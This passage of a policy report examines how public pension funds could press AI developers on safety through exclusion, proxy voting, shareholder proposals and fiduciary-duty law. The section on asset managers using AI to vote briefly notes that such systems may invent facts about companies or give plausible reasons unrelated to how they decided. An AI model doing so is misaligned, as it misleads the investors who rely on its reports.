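In 2021, Norway's parliament unanimously affirmed two equally important aims for the fund, earning good returns and avoiding ownership of companies that cause or contribute to serious ethical violations. The second aim is meant to avoid complicity. On this view, Norwegians should not live off the profits of serious abuse, even if another investor buys the shares and the abuse continues. This reason for selling does not depend on changing the company, so calculations about the cost of capital do not refute it.

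It is hard to decide how close a connection makes an investor complicit. Norway is buying frigates from BAE Systems, but its fund cannot own BAE's shares because the company helps produce nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg calls this a paradox. A government that used an AI developer's models while its fund refused the shares would be open to the same criticism. The government could reasonably reply that buying a product for its own use differs from profiting from every use of it, but many citizens would find the distinction hard to follow.

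Exclusion can also set a public standard. Tollersrud writes that many countries copied the Norwegian model, and KLP, a Norwegian pension company, says in *Exclusion and dialogue* that it takes the fund's exclusions into account when making its own. A published finding that an AI developer had ignored dangerous test results would reach regulators, customers and staff as well as investors. Such an exclusion would also cause diplomatic problems. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* warns that people may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly. The United States government would probably see the exclusion of a leading American AI company that way.

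The third argument for exclusion is Hirschman's point that voice works better when exit is possible. The Council's records offer some support for this. The Council met about 125 companies between 2015 and 2025, mostly at the companies' request, which suggests that they cared about the outcome. Observation ended for 12 companies in those years. The fund excluded two and took the other ten off the list because the risk was no longer unacceptable. In 2023 Norges Bank put two companies under observation over their partnership with a state-owned telecoms company in Myanmar. Both have since separated their organisation and finances from it and begun regular human rights checks.

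These companies may have had other reasons to change, and nobody has compared them with similar companies that the Council left alone. The fund also lifted 20 exclusions in the same period, but a company can get its exclusion lifted by selling the offending business, which may continue under another owner. The Myanmar case is the most persuasive because the companies changed while the fund still held their shares and could sell them.

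Suspending the rules weakened that threat. Hellestveit believes Norway has lost power as a driver of ethical investment (Gjerde and Andreassen, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*, 2026). Norges Bank may still sell shares under its ordinary mandate, but large sales are now harder. The Norwegian government used to remove excluded companies from the fund's benchmark index, so not holding them did not count as deviating from the index. If the bank sold its Alphabet shares today, the company would stay in the index, and the sale would use up part of the bank's limited freedom to deviate from it.

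Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft also know that parliament changed the rules to avoid selling their shares, so a threat to sell a technology giant is no longer very believable. The fund can still vote against directors and criticise a company in public, so Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, overstated the effect when he said it meant that a big enough company "can do whatever you want". The fund could threaten to buy none of a developer's new shares or bonds until it publishes its safety results. That threat would be cheaper to carry out than a sale, and the fund would keep its votes.

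## Proxy advisers and the rules for getting on the ballot

A fund that keeps its shares in an AI developer needs proposals to vote on and some way to judge them. Most funds pay a proxy adviser to help them judge proposals, but Glass Lewis, one of the two big advisers, now plans to stop giving standard recommendations. In the United States, an SEC rule has determined since 1942 which shareholder proposals a company must put on its ballot, and the SEC has proposed abolishing it.

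### What ISS and Glass Lewis sell

ISS opened in 1985 and at first served mainly public pension funds and other investors interested in governance. Glass Lewis followed in 2003. *Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that ISS has more than 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300, and that the two are widely thought to control over 90% of the American market. Both firms sell research on each company's ballot, recommendations on how to vote, and software that casts the votes.

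A pension fund with shares in 3,000 companies and two governance staff would have to cover about twelve meetings a working day, and far more in spring, when most American companies hold them. Even Norway's fund, which has its own voting team, uses ISS. Using a proxy adviser also gives investment managers some legal protection. Under a 2003 SEC rule, a manager can follow a policy set in advance and based on an independent firm's recommendations to show that a conflict of interest did not sway a vote. Some investors may therefore follow an adviser without finding the advice very informative.

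An adviser's house policy is the set of rules it applies by default. A client can instead write its own policy and pay the adviser to apply it, so the same firm may advise one fund to support a proposal on AI audits and another to oppose it. A fund that votes as ISS recommends may therefore be following its own policy. In *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) found that 80% of funds in one major adviser's data received customised recommendations. These differed from the house recommendation on more than 20% of ballots, according to ECGI's *Custom proxy advice and the architecture of shareholder voice*.

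The voting software investors use also seems to matter. In *The proxy advisory industry*, Chong Shu looked at investors who buy advice from both firms. Those who vote through ISS's system agree with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those who use Glass Lewis's system agree with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. Convenience could explain this, though investors may also choose the system of the firm they already trust. Shu finds that a growing number of investors, especially smaller ones and those offering index funds, vote exactly as their adviser recommends.

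### How many votes a recommendation moves

In 2026, proposals on social subjects averaged 34% support when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them, according to Cooley. The averages for environmental proposals were 33% and 14%. These gaps overstate ISS's influence, because ISS presumably tends to back well-drafted requests about real problems, which many investors would vote for without any advice. Cooley cautions that the figures show correlation, not causation.

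Malenko and Shen (2018) found a way to isolate ISS's influence on executive pay votes. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's pay in depth only if its shareholder returns over both one year and three years were below its industry's median. Companies just below the median differed from those just above it by little more than luck, but they were much more likely to get a negative recommendation. A sudden drop in shareholder support at the median would therefore probably be due to ISS.

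Companies just below the cutoff were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation from ISS, and support for their pay plans was about five points lower. Dividing five points by 20% suggests that a negative recommendation lowered support by about 25 points, and more careful estimates were close to that. Malenko and Shen found no such drop in votes on directors, to which ISS did not apply the rule, or in pay votes in 2012, after ISS had abandoned it. Their main comparison used only 403 votes, so the estimate is imprecise, but wider comparisons gave similar results.

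For pay, the raw gap was also around 25 points, so the simple comparison was about right. Malenko and Shen warn against extending this to other kinds of vote, where investors may do more of their own research. Shareholder proposals also vary more in quality than pay plans do, so the 24-point gap for social proposals probably overstates ISS's influence. In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan estimate that an ISS recommendation shifts only 6% to 10% of votes after allowing for other things investors care about. But that estimate assumes that, without ISS, institutions would vote as individual investors do.

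Individual investors hardly react to ISS's recommendations. Larcker and Tayan (2024) cite research in which ISS's opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions but only 2% among individuals. The contrast suggests that ISS does more than identify proposals that everyone dislikes, although many individuals probably never read the ballot closely.

Even if the low estimates are right, ISS's recommendation could matter for an AI proposal. The request for Alphabet's audit committee to oversee AI won 3.7% of the vote, below the 5% it needed to be sure of a place on later ballots. If ISS opposed it, a switch to support that moved 6% of the outside vote would have added about two points to the official result and lifted it above 5%, though the proposal would still have lost by a very wide margin.

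There is less evidence on public pension funds. *The Role of Public Pension Funds in Governance* (2018) finds that funds that decide their own votes are more likely to favour shareholder proposals than funds that leave voting to outside managers. Their support is strongest for proposals from other public pension funds. Shu's finding about smaller investors suggests that a small city or county fund is more likely than CalPERS to follow its adviser closely. *Another Link in the Chain* (2020) finds little sign of systematic over-reliance on proxy advisers in votes on environmental and social proposals, but it studied asset managers, most of which supported such proposals less often than ISS recommended.

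### The advisers' own rules on AI

Glass Lewis added AI to its American house policy in 2025, with almost the same wording as the San Francisco pension fund's policy, described earlier. Under the Glass Lewis policy, companies should have strong internal controls and disclose how the board oversees AI, but directors generally risk a negative recommendation only after material harm to shareholders.

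An adviser can therefore influence a fund's rules as well as its individual votes. Counting how often the fund follows the adviser's house recommendations would not measure the adviser's influence on those rules. Glass Lewis's rule, like San Francisco's, might not cover an AI accident that hurt only other companies.

ISS's American guidelines for 2025 had no comparable section on AI, though ISS could still oppose directors under its general rule on serious failures of risk oversight. Both firms judge shareholder proposals on AI case by case, and neither routinely publishes its recommendations, which it sells to clients. Glass Lewis's review of the 2026 proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gives the vote results but not what the firm recommended. The Alphabet proposals on AI data and misinformation got estimated outside support close to the average for social proposals that ISS backed, so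 ISS may have supported them. This is only a guess, because investors could have backed them for their own reasons.

### The campaign against proxy advice

Texas Senate Bill 2337, passed in 2025, requires proxy advisers to warn clients and the company when a recommendation rests on non-financial factors, such as environmental or social goals. It also places duties on advisers that give conflicting recommendations to different clients. The law covers companies incorporated or headquartered in Texas, and SpaceX is the only leading AI developer in that group.

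ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. In August 2025 a federal judge in Austin temporarily barred the state from enforcing it against them. Reason Foundation's *Proxy firms’ lawsuits highlight need for public pension systems to prioritize investment* sides with Texas, arguing that flawed advice lowers pension funds' returns and leaves taxpayers to pay.

It is unclear how such a law would treat advice on AI safety. If an adviser supported a request for safety tests because an unsafe model could lead to lawsuits, its reason would be financial. If it cited danger to the public, it would probably have to print the warning. A universal owner's reason falls in between, because it is financial but concerns losses at other companies.

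The federal government followed in December 2025, when an executive order from President Trump criticised the advisers' politics and told the SEC to review its rules on them and consider requiring more disclosure of their methods and conflicts of interest. Zepralka and colleagues report that, a month later, the head of the SEC division that oversees investment managers questioned whether a manager who routinely follows standard recommendations without independent analysis has met its duty to clients. The Labor Department also issued guidance on proxy advice, but the federal pension law it enforces does not cover state and local government funds. Federal pressure would mostly reach those funds through the outside managers they hire.

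Glass Lewis had already announced in October 2025 that it would drop its house voting recommendations. The firm said a single perspective no longer served its clients, while The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025) links the decision to Republican criticism. Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch 'benchmark' or 'house' policies from 2027* (2025) reports that ISS had recently launched research without voting recommendations, but ISS has not announced an end to its own house policy.

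Glass Lewis plans to offer four reports instead, described in Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework*. The right-hand column of the table is inferred from those descriptions.

| Report | Approach | Likely view of a request to publish AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Business Fundamentals | More leeway for boards with strong shareholder returns | Against, while AI shares do well |
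| Foundational Governance | Strict on core governance practices | For, if board oversight looks weak |
| Global Stewardship | Adds sustainability risks that could hurt the company's value | For, if the company itself could lose money |
| Sustainability Focused | Counts risks that may emerge over time or across a portfolio | Most likely to be for |

The last report comes close to universal-owner theory because it covers investors' interest in the stability of whole markets. A pension fund that now accepts the house policy will have to choose one of the four or write its own rules. For AI proposals, that choice could matter more than how the fund later decides any single vote, and it would be politically sensitive in many states.

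The house policy still applies to reports from January to August 2027, and the new reports should start that September. In *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), Meridian expects little effect on votes about pay and directors, because the reports will largely match how clients already vote. It expects them to differ much more on environmental and social concerns.

### Asset managers that let AI decide

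*AI Stewardship in Motion* reports that JP Morgan and Wells Fargo are cutting ties with proxy advisers and will rely on internal AI systems for voting decisions instead. Brian Daly, the SEC official who questioned routine reliance on advisers, has suggested that managers could use AI agents to produce recommendations and cast votes.

This could help small public funds. A fund with two governance staff could write a detailed policy on AI safety and have a system check every ballot against it, which only large investors used to be able to afford. The fund could also publish a specific written reason for each vote, which even NBIM rarely does.

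The system could also invent facts about a company, or give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its decision. *AI Stewardship in Motion* warns that a system trained on past votes and ordinary financial measures may have trouble accounting for harm that falls outside the company. A system trained on the votes of 2026, when investors rejected every AI proposal, might learn that a prudent investor always rejects them.

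Using an AI model to vote on matters that affect its developer may also create a conflict of interest. If a manager used Google's Gemini to decide on a proposal about the safety of Gemini, the fund's members could doubt the result even if nobody had tampered with the model. A public fund can reduce these problems by testing the system on old ballots, using models from more than one developer and having staff decide any vote that concerns an AI company. If it hires outside managers to vote, it should ask whether they use AI and who checks the results.

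### How a proposal reaches the ballot

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 generally requires a company to include a shareholder's proposal in its meeting documents unless it has one of the procedural or substantive reasons listed in the rule for leaving it out (Morgan Lewis, *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Major Changes to Rule 14a-8*, 2025). Without the rule, a small shareholder who wanted a vote would usually have to pay to send documents to all the other shareholders.

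A company can exclude a shareholder proposal for procedural reasons, such as a missed deadline or the proposer owning too little stock, or for substantive ones. For AI safety, the most important substantive reason is that a proposal deals with the company's ordinary business or tries to micromanage the company. Google could easily exclude a request that it run a particular test on every model for this reason, but a request for a report on how directors review test results would be harder to exclude. In February 2025, SEC staff withdrew guidance on this exclusion that had been more favourable to shareholders.

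Until November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal from its ballot normally asked SEC staff whether they agreed that it could. The staff's answer was not binding, but it usually settled the dispute cheaply. In January 2024 staff declined requests from Apple and Disney to exclude AI ethics proposals submitted by the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation. The proposal at Apple then received more than a third of the votes.

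### The 2026 season without a referee

On 17 November 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that its staff would stop judging nearly all exclusions of shareholder proposals for the coming season, citing the backlog after a government shutdown among its reasons. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion at least 80 days before filing their meeting documents. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, staff would reply that they did not object, without checking whether the declaration was true. Staff would still judge whether a proposal was improper under state law, but no company asked them to do so that season.

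Companies sent about 191 exclusion notices, by Zepralka and colleagues' count. Staff answered 158 with a letter of no objection, and companies withdrew 18. Shareholders who wanted a neutral decision had to go to court. Six did, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). In one of those cases, a federal court in Massachusetts ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include the proposal. A public pension fund can afford such a suit more easily than a small charity, though even a large fund may hesitate to pay lawyers over an advisory vote.

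The change seems to have kept some proposals off Amazon's ballot. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the sponsors withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, including one on responsible AI, and none came to a vote. If a third had survived, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on about two of them. With so few proposals, the difference could be due to chance, and some sponsors may have withdrawn after reaching an agreement.

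Companies in general did not become more aggressive about excluding proposals. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee* (2026) cites Reuters figures showing that companies had included 66% of known proposals on their ballots by mid-June 2026, compared with 59% a year earlier. But investors filed 17% fewer proposals, and some probably gave up on requests they expected companies to reject. AI proposals have reached a vote more often than most, about 90% of the time since 2024, so exclusion has been a much smaller obstacle for them than other investors' lack of support.

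The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) asked the SEC to return to its old process for handling companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, took the opposite view of the season, saying that "the world did not end" when staff stopped answering, according to Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026). On 14 August, staff stopped responding to exclusion requests altogether, under the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026).

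Proxy advisers can put some pressure on companies that abuse their freedom to exclude shareholder proposals. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) interprets the policy as letting Glass Lewis oppose directors who exclude important proposals. Once Glass Lewis has four sets of recommendations instead of one, that threat will probably put less pressure on companies.

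### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state law, which normally governs the relationship between a company and its shareholders. It also thinks the federal rule may have discouraged states from writing their own. Under the proposal, state law and each company's governing documents would determine what shareholders can put to a vote.

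No American state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. More than a dozen state treasurers have signed a letter against the regulator's plan. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points for opponents, adds that boards can often change the relevant bylaws without asking shareholders.

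McRitchie reports that the SEC expects savings of $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal, and that it puts no dollar value on the rule's benefits. At that rate, the ten proposals at Alphabet cost about half a million dollars, which is trivial for a company worth more than $4 trillion but would matter more to a small one. Opponents cite research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which companies' shares gained about 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That is good evidence for keeping votes on governance, but weak evidence about the value of AI proposals, none of which has passed. The SEC's argument about its legal powers is more serious than its argument about cost, because a rule can exceed an agency's authority even if it is useful.

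A second change would make it harder to raise a proposal at the meeting itself. Most shareholders vote in advance by sending management a form, called a proxy, with their instructions. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would let managers use those proxies to vote as they wish on proposals missing from the form, unless a shareholder opts out. Suppose a pension fund raises an AI safety proposal at a meeting, and holders of 80% of the votes have sent in proxies. If holders of 20% of all votes opted out, managers could cast the remaining 60% against the proposal and defeat it. The release also discusses reversing the default, so that managers could use only the votes of shareholders who opted in.

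Investors are also losing the ability to campaign by posting notices to other shareholders in the SEC's public database. In January 2026, SEC staff began objecting to notices from holders of $5 million or less of a company's stock, according to JD Supra's *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation*. The SEC has since proposed ending the notices for everyone. Large public funds would lose less than small sponsors, because the press reports the funds' views and they can publish their votes on their websites.

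The public comment period ended on 20 November, and McRitchie thinks the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. If the SEC repeals the rule, large funds will still get meetings with management, but they will have far fewer votes on AI. All 21 votes by Norway's fund described earlier were on shareholder proposals. Director elections would remain on every company's ballot, so a fund would have to decide whether a missing safety report is a good enough reason to oppose a director.

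## What the law of fiduciary duty lets a public fund ask

The trustees of a pension fund owe its members a fiduciary duty, meaning they must manage the money loyally and prudently for them. Trustees who vote against a director over a missing safety report may therefore have to justify that vote in court. Whether they may press an AI company for more safety depends on their reasons as well as on what they ask for.

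### Loyalty, prudence and motive

The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests trustees serve, and the duty of prudence concerns how carefully they do it. The best-known American statement of both is in ERISA, the federal law on private pension plans. ERISA requires trustees to act solely in members' interest, for the exclusive purpose of paying benefits and covering the plan's costs (Martin, Amert and colleagues, 2026, *Spence v. American Airlines*). Trustees must also show the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the field. Many state laws on public plans use similar words. California's constitution, which governs CalPERS and CalSTRS, also lists keeping employers' contributions down among the purposes a board must serve.

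On a strict reading of the duty of loyalty, whether a trustee may vote for a report on AI safety tests depends on the trustee's reason. A trustee who believes that an accident could cost the fund money has what lawyers call a financial aim, and meets the duty. A trustee who casts the same vote because AI endangers humanity, and would do so even if it made members poorer, has a non-financial aim and fails the duty by using members' savings for a cause. Many trustees will have both aims. They are safest if the financial reason would have been enough by itself and they wrote it down before voting.

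### The American Airlines case

Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued American Airlines over its employees' retirement plans. BlackRock managed money for the plans and voted their shares, and Spence argued that it used those votes to pursue social and political aims at the expense of returns. In January 2025, after a trial, Judge Reed O'Connor found that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty. He found that the airline's own climate goals and BlackRock's position as one of its largest shareholders had both influenced how it ran the plans.

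The judge rejected the claim of imprudence because the airline had done what other plan managers did, though he accused the industry of rigging that standard. The final judgment in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) awarded no damages because Spence had not shown that the plans lost money. But it barred the airline from allowing proxy votes or other stewardship aimed at "non-pecuniary ends". In February 2026 the judge refused to reconsider and awarded Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million. The Climate Litigation Database's record of the case lists no later ruling.

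The decision comes from a single trial court and applies ERISA, so it does not bind any public fund, though a judge in a public fund's case could find it persuasive. It also depended on an employer's conflict of interest in managing its staff's savings. A public fund has no corporate parent, but elected officials often sit on its board. If a state treasurer campaigned on AI safety and then steered the pension fund's votes, a plaintiff could argue that the treasurer had mixed two roles, as the airline did.

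Even under this injunction, a fund could vote for AI safety to protect its returns. The airline must certify each year that votes serve solely to maximise members' long-term financial returns, and preventing expensive accidents can serve that purpose. A separate clause on investment objectives is stricter and requires "provable financial performance". Trustees would find that standard much harder to meet for AI safety than for a governance reform with a record of share-price gains, because nobody can prove the financial value of preventing an accident that has never happened.

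Martin and colleagues report that the House of Representatives has approved a bill to curb ESG investing in ERISA plans, and that the Labor Department intends to replace a Biden-era rule more favorable to such investing. These changes would affect public funds mainly through their outside managers, as with the federal pressure over proxy advice.

### New York's pensioners and fossil fuels

Three of New York City's pension funds sold their shares in companies that own fossil fuel reserves. Several members sued, arguing that the trustees had breached their duty by moving money into "green" investments. Five judges of the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys* (2025). The members had no standing, or right to sue, because the city's plans pay them a fixed monthly sum regardless of how the investments perform. The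 judges drew on the US Supreme Court's decision in *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), which concerned a private plan of the same kind. By contrast, American Airlines' employees could sue over their retirement plan because the value of their accounts rose and fell with the investments.

New York's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2025. Brad Lander, the New York City Comptroller, welcomed the refusal and called climate change a clear financial risk (NYC Comptroller, 2025). A court would want a trustee to give this kind of reason.

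The judges never decided whether the sale was loyal or prudent, but they added that politically accountable trustees have discretion over investments, and that neither courts nor the legislature may encroach on it. A New York City fund that asked an AI company for safety tests would therefore face little legal risk from its own pensioners. That might change if the fund were so short of money that it could miss payments, since the judges noted that nobody had given any support for that fear. Other states may allow suits that New York does not, and a state official might be able to sue where a pensioner cannot. Trustees also do not owe their main duty to the taxpayers who would make up any loss.

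### The British test for non-financial aims

British law is more open about aims other than money. In 2014 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, concluded that pension trustees should take account of anything financially material to an investment, including environmental and social matters. The Law Commission's *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* also sets out when they may act on a non-financial concern:

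1. They have good reason to think that scheme members share the concern.
2. There is no risk of significant financial detriment to the fund.

Six years later the UK Supreme Court endorsed much the same test in a case about public funds, *R (on the application of Palestine Solidarity Campaign Ltd and another)* (2020). Local councils in England and Wales run pension funds for their employees. In 2016 the government issued investment guidance telling councils not to use pension policy for boycotts of foreign nations or British defence companies, unless the government had itself imposed sanctions, and not to pursue policies contrary to British foreign or defence policy. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign challenged both passages, and the court held by three to two that the minister had exceeded his powers.

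Lord Wilson reasoned that Parliament had let the minister tell councils how to approach non-financial decisions, but not what to avoid buying. He regarded the councils as quasi-trustees and the fund as the employees' money, not the public's. The two dissenting judges thought that people were likely to identify the funds with the British state, and that the government therefore had a legitimate interest in stopping boycotts that could undermine its foreign policy.

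The case gives councils limited protection, because the court did not rule that any particular boycott was lawful, and in 2022 Parliament gave ministers the power to restrict investment decisions that conflict with foreign and defence policy. Lord Wilson's account of councils' duties is more relevant to AI, because he treated the two conditions as uncontroversial.

The court refers to a "significant risk of financial detriment", whereas the Law Commission refers to a risk of significant detriment. Read literally, the court's wording would rule out a request certain to cost the fund £100, while the Commission's would allow it. A request with a remote chance of losing a tenth of the fund might pass the court's test but fail the Commission's. Trustees can satisfy both by choosing requests with a small expected cost and a small worst-case cost.

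Charities have more freedom. In *Butler-Sloss* (2022), the High Court approved a policy proposed by the trustees of two charities to align their investments with the Paris Agreement on climate change, even though it might lower their returns. The Charity Commission's *Charities and investment matters* (2023) reproduces the judge's ten principles, under which trustees may exclude investments that they reasonably believe could conflict with the charity's purposes. They must weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against the likely financial loss. They should be careful about decisions made on purely moral grounds, since supporters may legitimately disagree. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a scholarly note on the case, finds that the judgment gave trustees more discretion than lawyers had previously recognised.

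A foundation set up to prevent catastrophes could rely on *Butler-Sloss* to refuse shares in a careless AI developer. A pension fund exists to pay pensions, so an unsafe model conflicts with that purpose only if it threatens the fund's money. The judge's last principle is more useful to pension trustees, at least by analogy. Under it, trustees who balance the relevant factors properly and adopt a reasonable policy have done their duty, even if a court would have chosen differently.

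### Norway's owner can change the aim

No Norwegian could bring a suit like Spence's against the oil fund. The state owns the money, individual citizens have no claim to a share of it, and under Norwegian law the fund cannot sue or be sued. Parliament and the finance ministry set the fund's mandate, and voters can hold them accountable for it at elections.

NBIM's present mandate puts returns first, so the fund's managers cannot spend money on AI safety for its own sake and, like CalPERS, need a financial reason for most of what they ask of companies. But Norway's parliament could tell NBIM to accept lower returns in exchange for safer AI, and it showed in November 2025 how quickly it can rewrite the fund's rules. If California's legislature gave CalPERS the same order, the order would probably face a challenge under the state constitution, because CalPERS holds its money in trust for its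 members.

### Three requests to an AI company

Consider a fund that wants a listed AI developer to do one of three things.

| Request | Financial reason | Non-financial reason, under the British test | What trustees should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | Strong | Available, but seldom needed | How the results bear on the company's value, and what it already publishes |
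| Delay a release at some cost to profit | Good if expected savings across the portfolio exceed the cost | Available if the fund's loss is small and members agree | Estimates of cost and benefit with their sources, and evidence of members' views |
| Stop building superintelligence | Weak | Fails if the loss could be large | Independent estimates of the risk, the returns given up, and whether rivals would stop too |

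Publishing test results costs the company little and gives shareholders information about a financial risk, since a model failure could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. Trustees would need only a short memo explaining this and noting what is missing from current reports. They should give the same financial reason in public, because a plaintiff would use a press release about saving humanity as evidence that they were not acting for returns.

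A delay is harder to justify because the company gives up profit. Suppose three more months of testing would cost an AI company $4 billion and lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company $100 billion and other listed companies $600 billion. The delay saves the company an expected $1 billion, so it ends up $3 billion worse off. The other companies save an expected $6 billion. A fund that owns 1.5% of every company loses $45 million on its shares in the AI company and gains $90 million on the rest.

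The trustees can therefore defend the request only by counting their whole portfolio, as universal-owner theory recommends. That argument fits the duty of loyalty well, since members' pensions depend on everything the fund owns, and American trust law judges an investment as part of a portfolio. But no court in these cases had to decide whether trustees may ask one company to sacrifice profit for the benefit of others. The estimate also depends heavily on how much the tests reduce the risk. If they lower the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, the fund loses $7.5 million. Trustees should get the figures from someone independent, record a range, and consider whether customers would move to a less careful rival.

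A British council fund can also act on its members' views if doing so doesn't risk a significant loss to the fund. If it has $5 billion in assets and owns 0.004% of the company, its share of the $4 billion cost is $160,000, or about 0.003% of the fund. A court would be unlikely to call that significant. The trustees would still need good reason to think members agree, and a survey that mentioned the possible cost would be better evidence than a general poll about AI.

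The third request is for the company to stop building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. If only one developer stopped, the fund would lose part of a valuable holding and the danger would hardly fall, because the others would carry on. A halt by all of them might greatly reduce the danger, but share prices would also fall sharply. If the eight AI-related companies that make up 40% of the S&P 500 lost 40% of their value, a fund that tracked the index would lose 16%. To justify that loss on financial grounds alone, the halt would have to remove about a 16% risk of the entire portfolio becoming worthless.

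Some AI researchers think the danger is that high, but many think it is far lower. Trustees who relied on the highest estimates would struggle to show that this choice was prudent. They couldn't rely on non-financial grounds either, because a possible loss of 16% is plainly significant. A fund worried about superintelligence could much more easily justify asking a company to publish the conditions under which it would stop, since that is a request for disclosure, like a request for test results.

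### When the harm falls on people and not on portfolios

Suppose criminals use an AI model in an attack that kills thousands of retired teachers in one state, and share prices barely move. The teachers' pension fund would lose almost nothing and might even gain, since it would stop paying most of the pensions of those who died. A duty defined by financial benefit gives the trustees no reason to try to prevent such an attack, even though the victims are the people they serve.

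American law gives trustees little support for pursuing members' non-financial interests. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), a case about employees who owned their employer's shares, the US Supreme Court read "benefits" in ERISA as financial benefits such as retirement income. State courts need not follow that reading for public funds, but they may. British law leaves some room. A summary on the legal site Mondaq quotes the Law Commission's report as classing improving members' quality of life as a non-financial aim, which trustees can pursue if they meet the report's two conditions. In *Cowan v Scargill*, a 1980s dispute over the mineworkers' pension fund, the judge held that members' best interests are normally financial. He accepted that "benefit" can have a wider meaning, but expected such cases to be very rare.

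Some British politicians have tried to widen fiduciary duty. According to IPE, the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed letting trustees weigh system-level considerations, members' views and the foreseeable effects of the companies they invest in. An amendment recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026) would have required guidance on how trustees may consider members' standards of living. The government proposed a more modest clause, under which ministers would issue statutory guidance on existing duties. CMS reports that the House of Lords defeated that clause, and the Pension Schemes Act 2026 leaves it out.

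The government published draft guidance anyway in November 2026. It covers long-term financial risks such as climate change, biodiversity loss and wider economic factors, according to Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation*. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, confirmed that it creates no new legal duties (UK Parliament, *Pension Funds*, 2026). The guidance should make trustees more confident about treating AI as a financial risk, but it doesn't make members' physical safety a financial interest.

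Those who want a wider duty argue that the present law makes trustees too timid. Baroness Hayman, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Baroness Hayman contributions to the Pension Schemes Bill 2024-26*, said that confusion about long-term risks leads to unjustified caution and a bias towards short-term returns. The IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, argued in a joint response to the Law Commission that the two-stage test leads trustees to believe they need not consider non-financial risks at all. A simpler argument is that pensions are meant to support people in old age, so it is odd to forbid trustees to consider whether members will live long enough to receive them.

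Opponents of a broader duty worry that it would make trustees less accountable. Members can compare a fund's return with an index, but trustees with several aims can always explain a bad year by pointing to another aim. The Conservative MP whose question Bell was answering wanted funds to put members' financial interests above political objectives. Governments may also be tempted to use a broader duty to steer pension money towards their own projects, and the dispute over boycotts shows that ministers do try to direct these funds.

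A wider duty could also work against AI safety. A trustee who believed that faster AI progress would cure the diseases killing members could oppose every delay for the members' own good. Trustees have no special knowledge for choosing between that view and the opposite one, and members would disagree.

The British test seems a reasonable compromise for American states to copy. It would let trustees consider members' physical safety when the cost to the fund is small, as it would be for disclosure and many short delays. Public funds would still lack authority to sacrifice much of members' savings to stop superintelligence, a decision that belongs with a legislature.

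## US state laws against ESG investing

Since 2021, several US state legislatures, nearly all controlled by Republicans, have restricted ESG investing, which takes environmental, social and governance matters into account. The sponsors mostly had climate change in mind, but some of the laws' wording would also cover votes on AI.

### Three kinds of law

Texas's Senate Bill 13 (2021) penalises financial firms that shun the oil and gas industry. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, lists companies that "boycott energy companies". Six state funds, including the teachers' pension fund, must then sell their holdings in any company on the list that does not stop its boycott within 90 days, unless selling would probably lose them money or make them deviate from their benchmark. Firms with ten or more employees must also promise not to boycott energy companies to get a public contract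 worth more than $100,000. The law became a model for other states, according to *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law* (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026).

A boycott includes "any action that is intended to penalize" a company for its fossil fuel business if that company has not pledged to exceed legal environmental standards. Actions with an "ordinary business purpose" do not count. A fund manager's vote for safety tests at Alphabet would not meet this definition, because it is unrelated to fossil fuels. But a legislature could easily adapt the wording, as Texas has done for firms that boycott Israel or the gun industry. If it replaced fossil fuels with AI and environmental standards with safety standards, the definition could cover a manager who opposed a director because the company refused to test beyond what the law required.

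Florida's House Bill 3 (2023) requires public pension funds to consider only "pecuniary" factors when they invest or vote, meaning factors they prudently expect to have a material effect on an investment's risk or returns. The funds may not accept lower returns or more risk to promote any other factor. When outside managers write to a company on the state's behalf about social or political interests, they must include a disclaimer that their views are not those of the people of Florida.

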